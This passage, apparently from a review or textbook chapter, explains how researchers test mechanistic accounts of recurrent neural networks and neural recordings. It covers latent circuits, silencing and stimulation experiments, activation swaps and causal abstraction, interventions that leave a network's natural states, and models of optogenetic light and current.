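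The reconciliation is incomplete, though. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, write the final effect of a pulse as s · i, where i is the immediate change in activity that the pulse causes and s is the selection vector. The difference in this effect between contexts is then

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

where Δ marks a difference between contexts and a bar marks an average over them. A network can use the first term, by changing the input, or the second, by changing the selection vector, or both. In the two-variable example, the input is fixed and the whole difference comes from the second term. Pagan and colleagues place an idealised latent circuit with suppression at the opposite extreme, where the whole difference comes from the input.

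They also found that the calculation Mante and colleagues used could not have detected a change in the input. That calculation uses the currents into the units as the network's state, so sensory input is added directly to the state and has the same immediate effect in every context. If the state is instead the units' firing rates, the input first passes through each unit's response function. When the cue inhibits a unit so strongly that it falls silent, sensory input to that unit no longer changes its rate, so i differs between the two contexts. Whether an analyst describes such a network as changing its inputs or its selection vector therefore depends partly on whether the analyst defines the state as currents or firing rates.

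### The monkey recordings

Langdon and Engel also fitted latent circuits to the monkey recordings from Mante and colleagues. They found significant suppression of irrelevant evidence in both animals, and inhibition from the context nodes to the irrelevant sensory nodes. Most of the suppression disappeared when they repeated the fit with all connections between nodes set to zero, consistent with the earlier regression analyses. How much suppression an analyst finds in these recordings therefore depends on whether the model includes interactions between latent variables.

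The evidence from the monkey recordings is weaker than that from the artificial network. The fitted circuits explained 88% of the variance within their own eight dimensions for one monkey and 76% for the other, but those dimensions contained only 11% and 7% of the total variance in the recordings. Without connections between nodes, the corresponding figures were 0.6% and 1.1%, which favours the model with connections.

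Langdon and Engel could not perturb the neurons after the recordings had been made, so they analysed the monkeys' errors instead. They chose trials on which colour and motion pointed to opposite choices, because an error there probably means that the monkey followed the irrelevant evidence. If suppression normally prevents such errors, irrelevant evidence should be less suppressed on error trials, and it was in both contexts and both monkeys.

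This supports their account but cannot replace a perturbation, because misreading the cue could cause both the wrong choice and the weaker suppression.

A model's good fit to recordings does not establish that its mechanism is correct. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted the same recordings with models in which context changed only the recurrent dynamics and models in which it changed only the inputs. Both explained the data about equally well. The models with changing inputs needed to modulate them by only about 38% for motion and 22% for colour, which is within the range of some attention effects in sensory areas. Simulations indicated that perturbing the activity would distinguish the two kinds of model.

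Recordings from other experiments do not all agree with the first monkey study either. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* reports, based on decoding, that medial prefrontal cortex encoded the relevant stimulus but not the irrelevant one. How much irrelevant evidence reaches prefrontal cortex may well differ between tasks, species and individuals.

### How many solutions does training find?

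One network is weak evidence of how networks solve a task, so Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from different random starting weights until all performed about equally well. They fitted 100 latent circuits to each network and kept the ten that best matched held-out trials.

The ten circuits fitted to the same network were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the best circuit's connections and those of the others. The connections varied about four times as much across networks as among fits to one network. If fits to a single network had disagreed as much as fits to different networks, the differences between networks could have been accidents of fitting. But the 0.98 figure applies only to the best tenth of the fits. Many of the other attempts never reached a good solution, so an analyst who fitted one or two circuits could easily get a wrong one.

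The circuits formed three clusters. In the largest, the two contexts and the two choices had roughly symmetrical connections. In the other two, the context nodes inhibited some sensory nodes more strongly, and stronger self-excitation of those nodes compensated for the inhibition. The internal activity of these networks was biased towards either the left or the right stimulus, although they performed as well as the others.

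Langdon and Engel checked that the clusters were real by taking a circuit fitted to one network, holding its connections fixed, and adjusting only Q to fit another network. The fit was significantly worse when the two networks came from different clusters. Still, all three clusters used inhibition from context nodes to suppress irrelevant evidence.

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on a similar task. Even using the calculation that can detect changes to the input, they found that most networks relied mainly on changes to the selection vector. They then designed networks directly, without training, and could place them anywhere between the extremes. All these networks could solve the task, and their average trajectories looked much like those recorded from animals. So training tends to find only some of the solutions that would fit the animal data. The rank of the weights also limits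 which solutions are possible. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* reports that a network with rank-one weights can select evidence only by changing its inputs, and that changing the selection vector requires additional dimensions.

The units' response function also matters. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained networks of 100 units with a ReLU, a tanh or a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that runs from zero to one). For each function, they trained 100 networks in which every unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, and 100 without this restriction. They then fitted latent circuits to the ten best networks in each group.

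In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, context nodes again inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes. The tanh networks instead relied on saturation, where a unit close to −1 or 1 barely responds to additional input. The cue pushed the irrelevant nodes close to 1 and the relevant nodes close to −1, and their effects on the output cancelled before the stimulus arrived. Evidence reaching the relevant nodes then moved them back into the steep part of the function, where they could affect the choice, while evidence reaching the irrelevant nodes only pushed them further into the flat part.

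These circuits should respond in opposite ways to stimuli stronger than any in training. Strong enough irrelevant evidence should overcome inhibition, but it should have no effect on a node that has already levelled off. Tolmachev and Engel ran the networks on such stimuli and confirmed both predictions. The ReLU and sigmoid networks began to follow the irrelevant evidence, while the tanh networks continued to ignore it.

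This test changed the network's input, not its internal activity or connections, so it checks the mechanism less directly than the rank-one changes did. The circuits also fitted less closely than in the 50-unit example, explaining 71% to 81% of the variance in activity for ReLU and sigmoid networks and about 90% for tanh networks. But the predictions concerned stimuli outside the training range, and an inaccurate account of the mechanism would probably have failed for at least one type of network.

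Langdon and Engel therefore found suppression in all 200 networks partly because they used units whose activity cannot be negative. Such units are more realistic in a model of the brain, since neurons cannot fire at negative rates. People are also susceptible to strong irrelevant stimuli, as in the Stroop effect, where a conflicting stimulus makes errors more likely. Unlike the tanh networks, the ReLU and sigmoid networks share this weakness.

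## What do silencing, stimulating and swapping activity each show?

Langdon and Engel changed one connection of a latent circuit, which requires access to every weight. Most perturbation tests change activity rather than connections, which is also possible in living tissue. The table lists the four common ways to do this. As before, r is the activity of all units and r_i is the activity of unit i.

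| Intervention | Operation | What a positive result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing or scaling | r_i → μ r_i for chosen units, with μ = 0 for silencing | The units' activity is necessary for the outcome |
| Brief pulse | r → r + Δ at one moment, after which the network runs freely | The change is sufficient to redirect later activity, or activity is stable against it |
| Sustained push or clamp | Add a current c to chosen units for a period, or hold a latent variable at a fixed value | The variable is sufficient to control the outcome |
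| Swap | r → r + P(r′ − r), where r′ is the activity on another trial and P keeps only the chosen axes | The swapped part carries specific content |

A variable is *necessary* for an outcome if removing it prevents the outcome. It is *sufficient* if setting it produces the outcome with the rest of the network unchanged. Suppose an output unit comes on whenever either of two units, A and B, is on. Silencing A makes no difference while B is on, so A is not necessary, but switching A on is sufficient. If the output unit needs both A and B, silencing A always prevents the output, while switching A on does nothing unless B is already on. Silencing alone can therefore miss A's role in the first network, and stimulating alone can miss it in the second.

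Neither silencing nor stimulating A establishes what A stands for. If A holds a remembered direction, swapping in its value from a trial with a different direction should make the network report that direction. A claim about what a variable stands for therefore needs a prediction for each value of the variable.

### Silencing and redundancy

The hand-built memory network, in which all units have the same weights, illustrates how redundancy can hide a group's role. Suppose an experimenter holds a fraction f of the units at zero. Only the remaining units contribute to the average κ, so a stable memory must satisfy

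κ = (1 − f) tanh(2κ)

This equation has a nonzero solution only if f is less than one half. Silencing 10% of the units lowers the positive state from 0.96 to 0.84, and silencing 25% lowers it to 0.64, but the output keeps its sign. Silencing any 50% of the units erases the memory, although no single unit is necessary for it. Silencing one unit at a time would therefore give a false negative for every unit, but silencing progressively larger groups would not.

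Silencing can give false positives because it also removes any general excitation the units supplied, and that loss may stop a computation in which they have no specific role. The usual control is to silence same-sized groups of randomly chosen units. Matching the groups for average activity as well is better, because silencing a more active unit removes more activity from the network.

The "kick neuron" experiment in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* combines silencing with scaling. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model that jumps at random between hidden states, each of which emits visible symbols with its own probabilities. The simplest model in the study has two states and a 5% chance of jumping at each time step. The researchers trained a network of 150 units to produce similar sequences with random noise as its only input.

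The trained network contains two sets of three kick neurons, one set for each direction of jump. The neurons in a set excite one another and inhibit the other set. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise, and each group excites one set of kick neurons and inhibits the other. While activity stays in one cluster of states, the total input to the kick neurons is negative, so their ReLU keeps them silent. Eventually the accumulated noise raises that input above zero, the kick neurons fire, and activity jumps to the other cluster.

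The researchers suppressed or amplified the kick neurons by multiplying their activity by a factor μ of 0 or 2. With μ at 0, activity made no jumps in a run where the original model would make about three. The network also lost the pairs of eigenvalues associated with its back-and-forth motion, and its dynamics reverted to a single resting state. With μ at 2, the network kept those pairs, but its jumps overshot. Applying the same factor to the noise drive reaching the neurons had matching effects, as we would expect if the noise acts through the kick neurons.

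This is strong evidence that the kick neurons are necessary for jumps, but the doubling experiment is weaker evidence that they are sufficient than it may seem. A silent kick neuron stays silent when its activity is doubled, so doubling can only exaggerate a jump that the noise has already begun. To find out whether three kick neurons can start a jump by themselves, an experimenter would have to add activity to them while the network lingers in a cluster. The control manipulation targeted neurons outside the noise-accumulating groups, so it tests the claim about noise more directly than the claim about the kick neurons. The natural control for the kick neurons would be to silence other sets of three neurons.

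An experimenter can also silence only some of a neuron's connections, to test one route by which it affects the output. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, an agent moves along a virtual track 200 units long and has to stop in a reward zone between 95 and 105. On half of the trials no cue marks the zone, so the agent's network of 512 neurons has to work out the agent's location from its speed. The researchers silenced one neuron at a time by setting its signals to other recurrent neurons to zero, but left its connections to the output layers intact. They then measured how far this shifted the place where the agent was most likely to stop, which they call the neuron's displacement score. Any shift therefore had to come from the change to the recurrent computation, not from the loss of the neuron's direct signal to the output.

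Scaling the activity of fewer than 2% of the neurons, chosen by their effects on behaviour, predictably shifted where the agent stopped. When the researchers chose neurons by their contribution to the main patterns of activity, they had to perturb more of them. The comparison somewhat favours the first group, because the researchers selected those neurons for their effect on stopping. It is still informative, because the effects of single neurons might not have combined or carried over to trials with variable speeds.

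### Donkey Kong transistors

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is the classic warning about silencing single parts. It applies standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers understand completely. The simulation covers all 3,510 main transistors, and its "behaviours" are the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

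Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each of three games. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors and made no difference for a similar number. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one.

No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. Transistors form simple circuits such as adders, which every program can use, and the games differ in which of these circuits they need while starting up. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". The lesions were clean, and each of the 186 transistors was necessary for starting one game in this test, but it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", because that infers a transistor's function from the name of the behaviour that failed.

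*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* suggests that its lesions of transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running games. Suppose someone claims that a certain transistor helps to carry a 1 from the lowest binary digit to the next, and that forcing it on makes the carry permanent. Then 4 + 2 should come out as 8, because the false carry adds 2, while 3 + 1 should still come out as 4, because that sum needs the carry anyway. A claim that the transistor merely supplies power to the adder would predict neither result. However, almost any claim that the transistor is important would predict that a game fails to start.

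For a recurrent network, the equivalent is to predict a trajectory. If the account of the kick circuit is right, then with only one set of kick neurons silenced, activity that starts in one cluster should stay there, while activity that starts in the other should cross once and then stay. Many kinds of damage could stop a network from jumping between clusters, but a general loss of excitation would not be expected to abolish jumps in one direction and preserve them in the other.

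### Brief pulses and recovery

A brief pulse is the most direct test of a claim about an attractor, because the network's own dynamics determine what happens after the pulse ends. If activity returns to its former course, that course is stable against that push. If activity moves to a different lasting state, the push was sufficient to redirect it. As in the hand-built network, the control is a push of equal size in a direction that should have no lasting effect.

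*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports such tests on networks that control agents in mazes and video games. Once an agent has learned its way through a maze, its network's activity runs around the same closed loop on every attempt. The researchers added random noise to the activity at one moment and compared the later trajectory with an undisturbed run. For very small pushes, they measured the average rate λ at which the distance δ between the two runs grew or shrank. Over K steps this is approximately

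λ ≈ (1/K) ln(δ_K / δ_0)

A rate of −0.01, for example, would shrink the distance to 37% of its starting value in 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, λ was mostly negative in the trained networks and positive in randomly initialised ones, where small differences grew.

Larger pushes also faded in the mazes and in most of the games. In two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, activity took much longer to settle. The researchers suggest that moving enemies and prey disturb the regular stream of observations that normally keeps the loop stable. In the mazes, the agent keeps receiving observations after the push, and these may help restore the activity, so recovery there does not prove that the network could have restored it alone.

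A perturbation can seem to have no effect if the network recovers before the experimenter measures the outcome. In the track-running network, the researchers changed the speed input for a single time step. The network's estimate of its location was wrong immediately afterwards but almost correct one step later. When the researchers removed the weaker patterns of connections before the second step, the error persisted, so those connections had been correcting the error.

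Too weak a pulse can also give a false negative, as in the four-unit network. A strong pulse can give a false positive, because it may change the outcome through variables other than its target. An experimenter should therefore predict the strength at which the outcome will change and test a range of strengths. A change at the predicted strength is much better evidence than a change that shows only that a large enough pulse has some effect.

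### Sustained pushes, clamps and dose

With a sustained push, duration matters as well as strength. In the hand-built memory network, adding a current c to every unit changes the equation for κ to

τ dκ/dt = −κ + tanh(2κ + c)

Suppose the network holds a positive memory and the current c is negative. The positive attractor exists as long as c is weaker than about −0.53. A current of −0.5 lowers κ from 0.96 to 0.80, however long it lasts, and κ recovers when the current stops. A current of −0.6 removes the attractor, but κ then falls slowly because its rate of change is close to zero near where the attractor was. After five time constants κ is still about 0.72, and the memory recovers if the current stops then. After 12 time constants κ has crossed zero, and the memory is reversed.

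An experimenter who tried only the weaker current, or only the shorter period, could wrongly conclude that κ does not hold the memory. Doubling the duration of the weaker current would not change the result, so strength and duration are not interchangeable. The equation predicts both the threshold and the delay, and an experimenter who knows the weights can check them.

Clamping holds a variable at a fixed value, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength. Researchers studying the track-running network clamped its principal components, the axes along which its activity varies most, in descending order of variance. At each time step they computed the components, replaced the chosen ones, and converted the result back into the activity of the 512 units. Because the components measure departures from average activity, clamping one to zero holds it at its average, which is usually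 gentler than forcing a neuron's activity to zero.

When all but the first four components were clamped to zero, the network could still track its location, but the agent earned fewer rewards. The agent needed 15 components to earn more than 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 when its speeds differed from those in training. The third component mattered only at these unfamiliar speeds. An experiment can therefore show that a variable is unnecessary only under the conditions tested.

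The sixth component accounted for just 4.1% of the variance in activity, but clamping it to zero reduced rewards on trials without a cue by 93%. Activity stayed on its usual path and firing rates stayed in their usual range, which suggests that the clamp had not simply broken the network. For comparison, the researchers increased all the recurrent weights by 10%. Rewards fell to 12.8%, and activity moved far outside its usual range. Both changes reduced rewards, so the researchers also had to examine activity to distinguish a specific effect from general disruption.

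To test what the first two components represent, the researchers held them at the values they normally take at particular places on the track. When the values came from a place far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped. When they came from a place in the zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. The two interventions are equally intrusive, so each serves as a control for the other. This is good evidence that the network uses the two components as the agent's location when deciding whether to stop.

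Clamping a variable that normally changes during a trial can produce a false positive, because losing that change may affect behaviour whatever value the experimenter chooses. Comparing clamps at several values guards against this. A false negative is likely if the network has a second copy of the variable that the clamp does not affect.

### Swapping part of the state

A swap replaces a variable's value with its value from another trial, so the experimenter does not have to invent one. Suppose the network of Dinc and colleagues, which remembers two signs, is holding two positives. Replacing the first latent variable with its value from a trial on which the first sign was negative should make the first output negative and leave the second positive. If the value instead comes from a trial on which the first sign was also positive, neither output should change, even if the two trials differ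 in other ways. This second swap is the control, because it disturbs the network in much the same way without changing the remembered sign.

Li and Liu (2025) used swaps to test necessity and sufficiency in their maze experiments, reported in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*. They trained a network with 128 hidden units on random 10-by-10 mazes. The agent saw only the nine cells around it. When it reached the goal, it returned to the start with its hidden state intact, so it could use what it had learned in later attempts.

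Li and Liu used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in the network's activity that best matched the shapes of the agent's routes. Correlations for the first five to ten directions were 0.8 to 0.9 or higher. They then ran an earlier version of the saved-state test described in the first section, with these directions as the latent dimensions to keep or randomise. The agent kept the head start it got from the saved state when only these directions were preserved and lost it when only these were randomised, so they were both sufficient and necessary for the head start.

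The typical convergence times match those in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, but the later study is not an independent replication, because both have the same first author and use the same kind of maze and network. The times are also histogram peaks, which don't show how much individual runs varied.

A head start is also a fairly coarse measure of what the state contains. A sharper test would be to insert the state from a different maze and check whether the agent first tries to follow that maze's route. If it does, it should do worse than an agent starting from scratch wherever that route leads into a wall.

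Swaps can give a false negative if another part of the network holds a copy of the variable and restores the old value. They can give a false positive if combining activity from two trials puts the network in a state it doesn't normally enter.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a network implements a simpler causal model, or algorithm. The algorithm consists of variables and rules for computing each variable from earlier ones. Roughly, it is an abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to part of the network's state and intervening on that part has the same effect as intervening on the variable.

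In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a task in which a network receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. But a network could perform the task perfectly without computing these intermediate results.

Swapping activity can test whether a network computes the same intermediate variables as a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm checks whether each of two pairs of items matches, then answers "yes" if the two results are the same. On a base trial, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the correct answer is "no". On a source trial, the left pair does not match. If the experimenter moves the "left pair" variable from the source trial to the base trial, the algorithm has two mismatches and answers "yes". If some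 part of the network's state holds this variable, swapping that part should also change the network's answer to "yes", although the correct answer for the base trial is still "no". Researchers repeat this for many pairs of trials and measure how often the network gives the algorithm's answer, which they call *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The variable may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, φ, which converts a layer's activity h into new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates with their values from the source trial, then convert the result back into activity with the inverse map. The map has to be reversible so that no information is lost. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search*, in which a computer adjusts φ until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. They used linear maps,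 which amount to rotating the axes.

### Can a flexible map make any network pass?

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
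- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps in which every inserted value is one that some input could produce. Roughly, it holds because every input leaves a unique trace, so the map can record the whole input in each part of the state. A swap then creates a combination of parts that ordinary inputs never produce, so the activity those inputs produce doesn't constrain where the inverse map sends it. The map can therefore, in effect, do the algorithm's work itself by sending each combination to a pattern of activity that leads to the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that such a pattern exists.

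Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable for many networks, though they note that the second and third can fail. The second condition seems doubtful for a noisy recurrent network with attractors. In the memory network, a strong positive pulse and a slightly weaker one lead to the same stable state, and noise soon hides any remaining difference. The proof covers only algorithms without feedback loops, but an analyst can describe a recurrent network as a chain of time steps, which has no loops, so the concern probably still applies to short runs.

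Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the matching task, a flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy with a randomly initialised network, where chance is 50%. They also tested whether language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters could name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learned the task, but flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size.

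One reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. When they tested a map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. An analyst can therefore require that a map generalise to examples that differ systematically from those used to find it. They have to differ in this way because the maps for untrained networks also worked on unseen examples of the familiar kind.

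Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest language model, the accuracy of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear map is the better guide, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. A linear map would also miss variables that are encoded non-linearly, as they appear to be in some networks. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may add some computation too. One compromise is to report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. Researchers have proposed similar measures for decoders but have not agreed on how much complexity to allow.

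The objection is strongest when the analyst uses the results of swaps to choose the map, as in distributed alignment search, because a high score then partly measures the success of the search. Langdon and Engel fitted a linear map to ordinary activity and choices, so the fitting did not ensure that their later changes to connections would have the predicted effects. Li and Liu likewise chose directions by how well they matched the agent's routes, then tested the effect of randomising those directions. Both tests could easily have failed, so their success is better evidence about the network than a high score from a map trained to produce it.

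## When can the intervention itself mislead?

A swap can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the proof by Sutter and colleagues depends on such states. Pushes and clamps can do the same. If the network then behaves as predicted, it may be using connections that play no part in its normal operation. Researchers who draw conclusions from a perturbation test assume that this is not happening. When they compare a model with a brain, they also assume that the light reaches the intended neurons and affects them as the simulated current affects the model's units.

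### Swaps that leave the natural states

The natural states of a network are those it reaches on ordinary inputs. Suppose a network has two units, and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The states (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) lie inside the disc. Replacing the second unit's activity in the first state with its activity in the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Each value is normal for its unit, but the network never produces the two together on ordinary inputs. If the natural states cover the disc evenly, about one in ten such replacements between randomly chosen states gives a state outside it.

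*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such swaps must eventually leave the set of natural states unless that set contains every combination of the values its units can take. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural state that has the first unit's value, swapping in the second unit's value from a natural state that has it, then the third, and so on. If no swap ever leaves the set, the finished combination must be a natural state too. A convex set (one without holes or dents) that contains every combination is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The natural states don't fill such a box when the units' activities constrain each other.

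Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move language models' activity from its natural states, which the proof does not show. One adds the average difference between two conditions to the activity. Another replaces the activity with a reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activity as a combination of a few features. The third is a version of distributed alignment search. For each method, they calculated how far the altered states would have to move, on average, for their distribution to match that of the natural states. This distance was always larger than the distance between two samples of natural states. They caution that this does not make earlier studies' conclusions wrong.

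### Harmless and harmful departures

Many claims still hold when an intervention puts the network in an unnatural state, as long as the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. If the next layer multiplies the activity h by weights W, then adding any v with Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged. Similarly, if later layers depend only on the sign of a variable, changing its value from 2 to 0.3 could create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output would stay the same.

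Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which a departure produces false support for a claim. Four units, with activities h₁ to h₄, drive three hidden units:

g₁ = [0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5]₊

g₂ = [h₂ − 0.5]₊

g₃ = [h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄]₊

The network answers "A" if the sum of g₁, g₂ and g₃ is above zero. Inputs of class A produce either the state (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates g₁, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates g₂. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three. No natural state activates g₃.

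Suppose an analyst believes that the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), carries the network's decision. Adding it to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to A, as predicted. But g₁ and g₂ are still at zero, and the whole score comes from g₃, which is never active in normal operation, so the test doesn't show how the network usually reaches its answer.

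When Grant and colleagues moved the altered state to the nearest mixture of the two natural A states, the network no longer answered A. They conclude that the departure from natural states had caused the change. However, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, which the network does not classify as A. A mixture of natural states need not be natural, so this kind of correction can introduce an error of its own.

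A departure from natural states can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and a context signal. In the altered state, the network answers A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Natural states can produce C only when the signal exceeds 1. An analyst who tested only signals below 0.75 would see the intended effect and miss the switch to C.

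Whether a departure is a problem depends on the claim. In the small network, the change is enough to produce the answer A for that state, but this doesn't show that the network recognises A that way.

### Keeping swaps close to natural states

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy to use while fitting the alignment map for a swap. They average natural states that already have the values the swap is meant to produce, and penalise the map for producing states far from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the states produced by the swaps closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

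In a test on artificial data with ten classes, maps fitted only to produce the right answers had a distance of 0.032 and an accuracy of 99.7%. Maps fitted only with the penalty had a distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 99.9%. The second accuracy is also better evidence about the network, because those maps were not fitted to produce the right answers after a swap.

The penalised maps also transferred better to a separate group of classes. Across 30 fitted maps, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in distance, from about 99% at zero distance. This is a modest benefit in a very simple setting. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and that the penalty suppresses harmless departures along with harmful ones.

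### Detecting an unnatural state

An analyst can also leave the intervention as it is and check where it puts the network. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, d, which scales each direction by how much the natural states vary along it:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average natural state and Σ is the table of variances and covariances between units. For states that cover the unit disc evenly, the variance is ¼ in every direction, so d is twice the distance from the centre. No natural state scores above 2, but (0.9, 0.9) scores 2.5, so an analyst would catch it.

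*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds this check into software for analysing reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The software flags swapped states that are far from natural ones, then labels each harmless if the swap had little effect and pernicious if the effect was large. These labels are only a rough guide, because a push along the variable the network uses may also have a large effect, and an effect that appears only in a particular context may be missed.

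The measure also assumes that the natural states form a single cluster. The hand-built memory network spends nearly all its time with κ near 0.96 or −0.96 and passes through zero only briefly when it switches from one memory to the other. But if it spends equal time in each memory, the average κ is zero, so the measure gives a state with κ at zero a distance of zero, as if it were typical.

Grant and colleagues describe a procedure that avoids this problem by comparing the altered state only with its nearest natural neighbours. The analyst finds the main directions in which those neighbours vary and treats the part of the altered state that lies outside those directions as the departure. The analyst then adds this departure to many natural states and checks whether the output ever changes. The procedure can still fail if the test states omit the context in which the departure matters.

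A state can also be natural on its own but not with the current input. If an analyst moves a whole state from a colour trial to a motion trial, the state will look normal on every distance measure, even though the network never has that state while receiving the motion cue. Analysts of recurrent networks should therefore check the inputs and the later trajectory as well as the state just after the swap.

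### Claims that require unnatural states

Some claims can only be tested by putting the network in states it doesn't normally reach. Without noise, the hand-built memory network sits at one of two values of κ between pulses. Recordings of those periods would look the same if every value of κ were stable and the pulses just moved the network between these two. Pushing κ to 0.2 distinguishes these cases, because κ returns to 0.96 only if that value is an attractor. Similarly, differences between units never arise in that network if every unit receives the same pulses, so an experimenter has to create them to find out whether they fade.

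Grant and colleagues accept this point, noting that an analyst may want to push activity in a supposedly inert direction to confirm that it is inert. A claim about an attractor predicts how the network behaves in nearby states, so putting the network into those states is a fair test. The claim does not usually cover states so extreme that most units are saturated. The same kind of test is possible in animals. *Cortical feedback loops bind distributed representations of working memory* reports that the effects of silencing faded during longer delays for one cortical area but not for another.

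### From light to a simulated current

An experimenter can choose how much current each unit in a model receives, but when stimulating neurons in tissue with light, the current depends on how far the light spreads, how much of the light-sensitive protein (the opsin) each neuron contains, and how that protein responds.

Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, calculate the first and last of these. The intensity I at distance r from the tip of an optical fibre is

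I(r) = I(0) ρ² / [(Sr + 1)(r + ρ)²]

where S measures how strongly the tissue scatters light and ρ depends on the fibre's width and optics. The resulting current P levels off as the light gets stronger:

P = P_max Iⁿ / (Kⁿ + Iⁿ)

In their calculation, P_max is 642 picoamperes, n is 0.76 and K is 0.84 milliwatts per square millimetre.

Suppose a fibre 0.2 millimetres wide emits 10 milliwatts per square millimetre. With their optical constants, the intensity is about 3.0 milliwatts per square millimetre at a distance of 0.1 millimetres and 0.28 at 0.5 millimetres. The light is almost 11 times weaker, but the current per neuron falls only from about 465 to 194 picoamperes. A thin shell of tissue at 0.5 millimetres also contains 25 times as many neurons as one at 0.1 millimetres, so it receives about ten times as much current in total.

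Lepperød and colleagues checked this reasoning against published recordings made while experimenters withdrew a fibre from the brain. When they scaled the recorded spiking by the number of neurons at each distance, total spiking again increased with distance. They concluded that this kind of stimulation is not local when many neurons contain the opsin.

*Bridging model and experiment in systems neuroscience with Cleo*, by Johnsen, Cruzado and colleagues (2025), presents software that adds simulated light sources, opsins and recording devices to a network of spiking neurons. Its simpler opsin model is

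I_opto = k × Irr × ρ_rel

where Irr is the light intensity at the neuron, ρ_rel is the neuron's opsin level relative to a standard of 1, and k is a gain that the user chooses. This formula suits abstract networks because k can convert light into whatever units the model uses.

The formula leaves out the levelling-off, which can make stimulation look more local than it is. In the fibre example, a neuron at 0.5 millimetres would receive 9% of the current of a neuron at 0.1 millimetres under the formula, but 42% under the saturating curve. Adjusting k cannot correct this, because k multiplies both currents equally.

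Cleo also includes a more detailed model in which the opsin moves between four states. It reproduces how a real current rises to a peak, settles to a lower plateau and decays after the light goes off. It also makes the current depend on the neuron's voltage, so it needs a neuron model with realistic voltages, which tanh units don't have. Johnsen and colleagues compared several combinations of neuron and opsin models with a much more detailed simulation. All the combinations matched the simulation at low rates of light pulses. At high rates, real firing should increase more slowly, but the simplest combination didn't reproduce this.

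Users can also specify what fraction of neurons contain the opsin and how the amount varies between them. Many simulations omit this variation. *Feasible closed-loop stimulation for neural latent dynamics control* uses Cleo with a current proportional to light intensity and the same opsin level in every neuron, though it caps the light at 75 milliwatts per square millimetre, as an experimenter might do to protect tissue. Uneven expression matters for a latent variable because it changes the direction of the push. If two neurons should receive equal currents but one contains twice as much opsin, the push is along (2, 1) instead of (1, 1).

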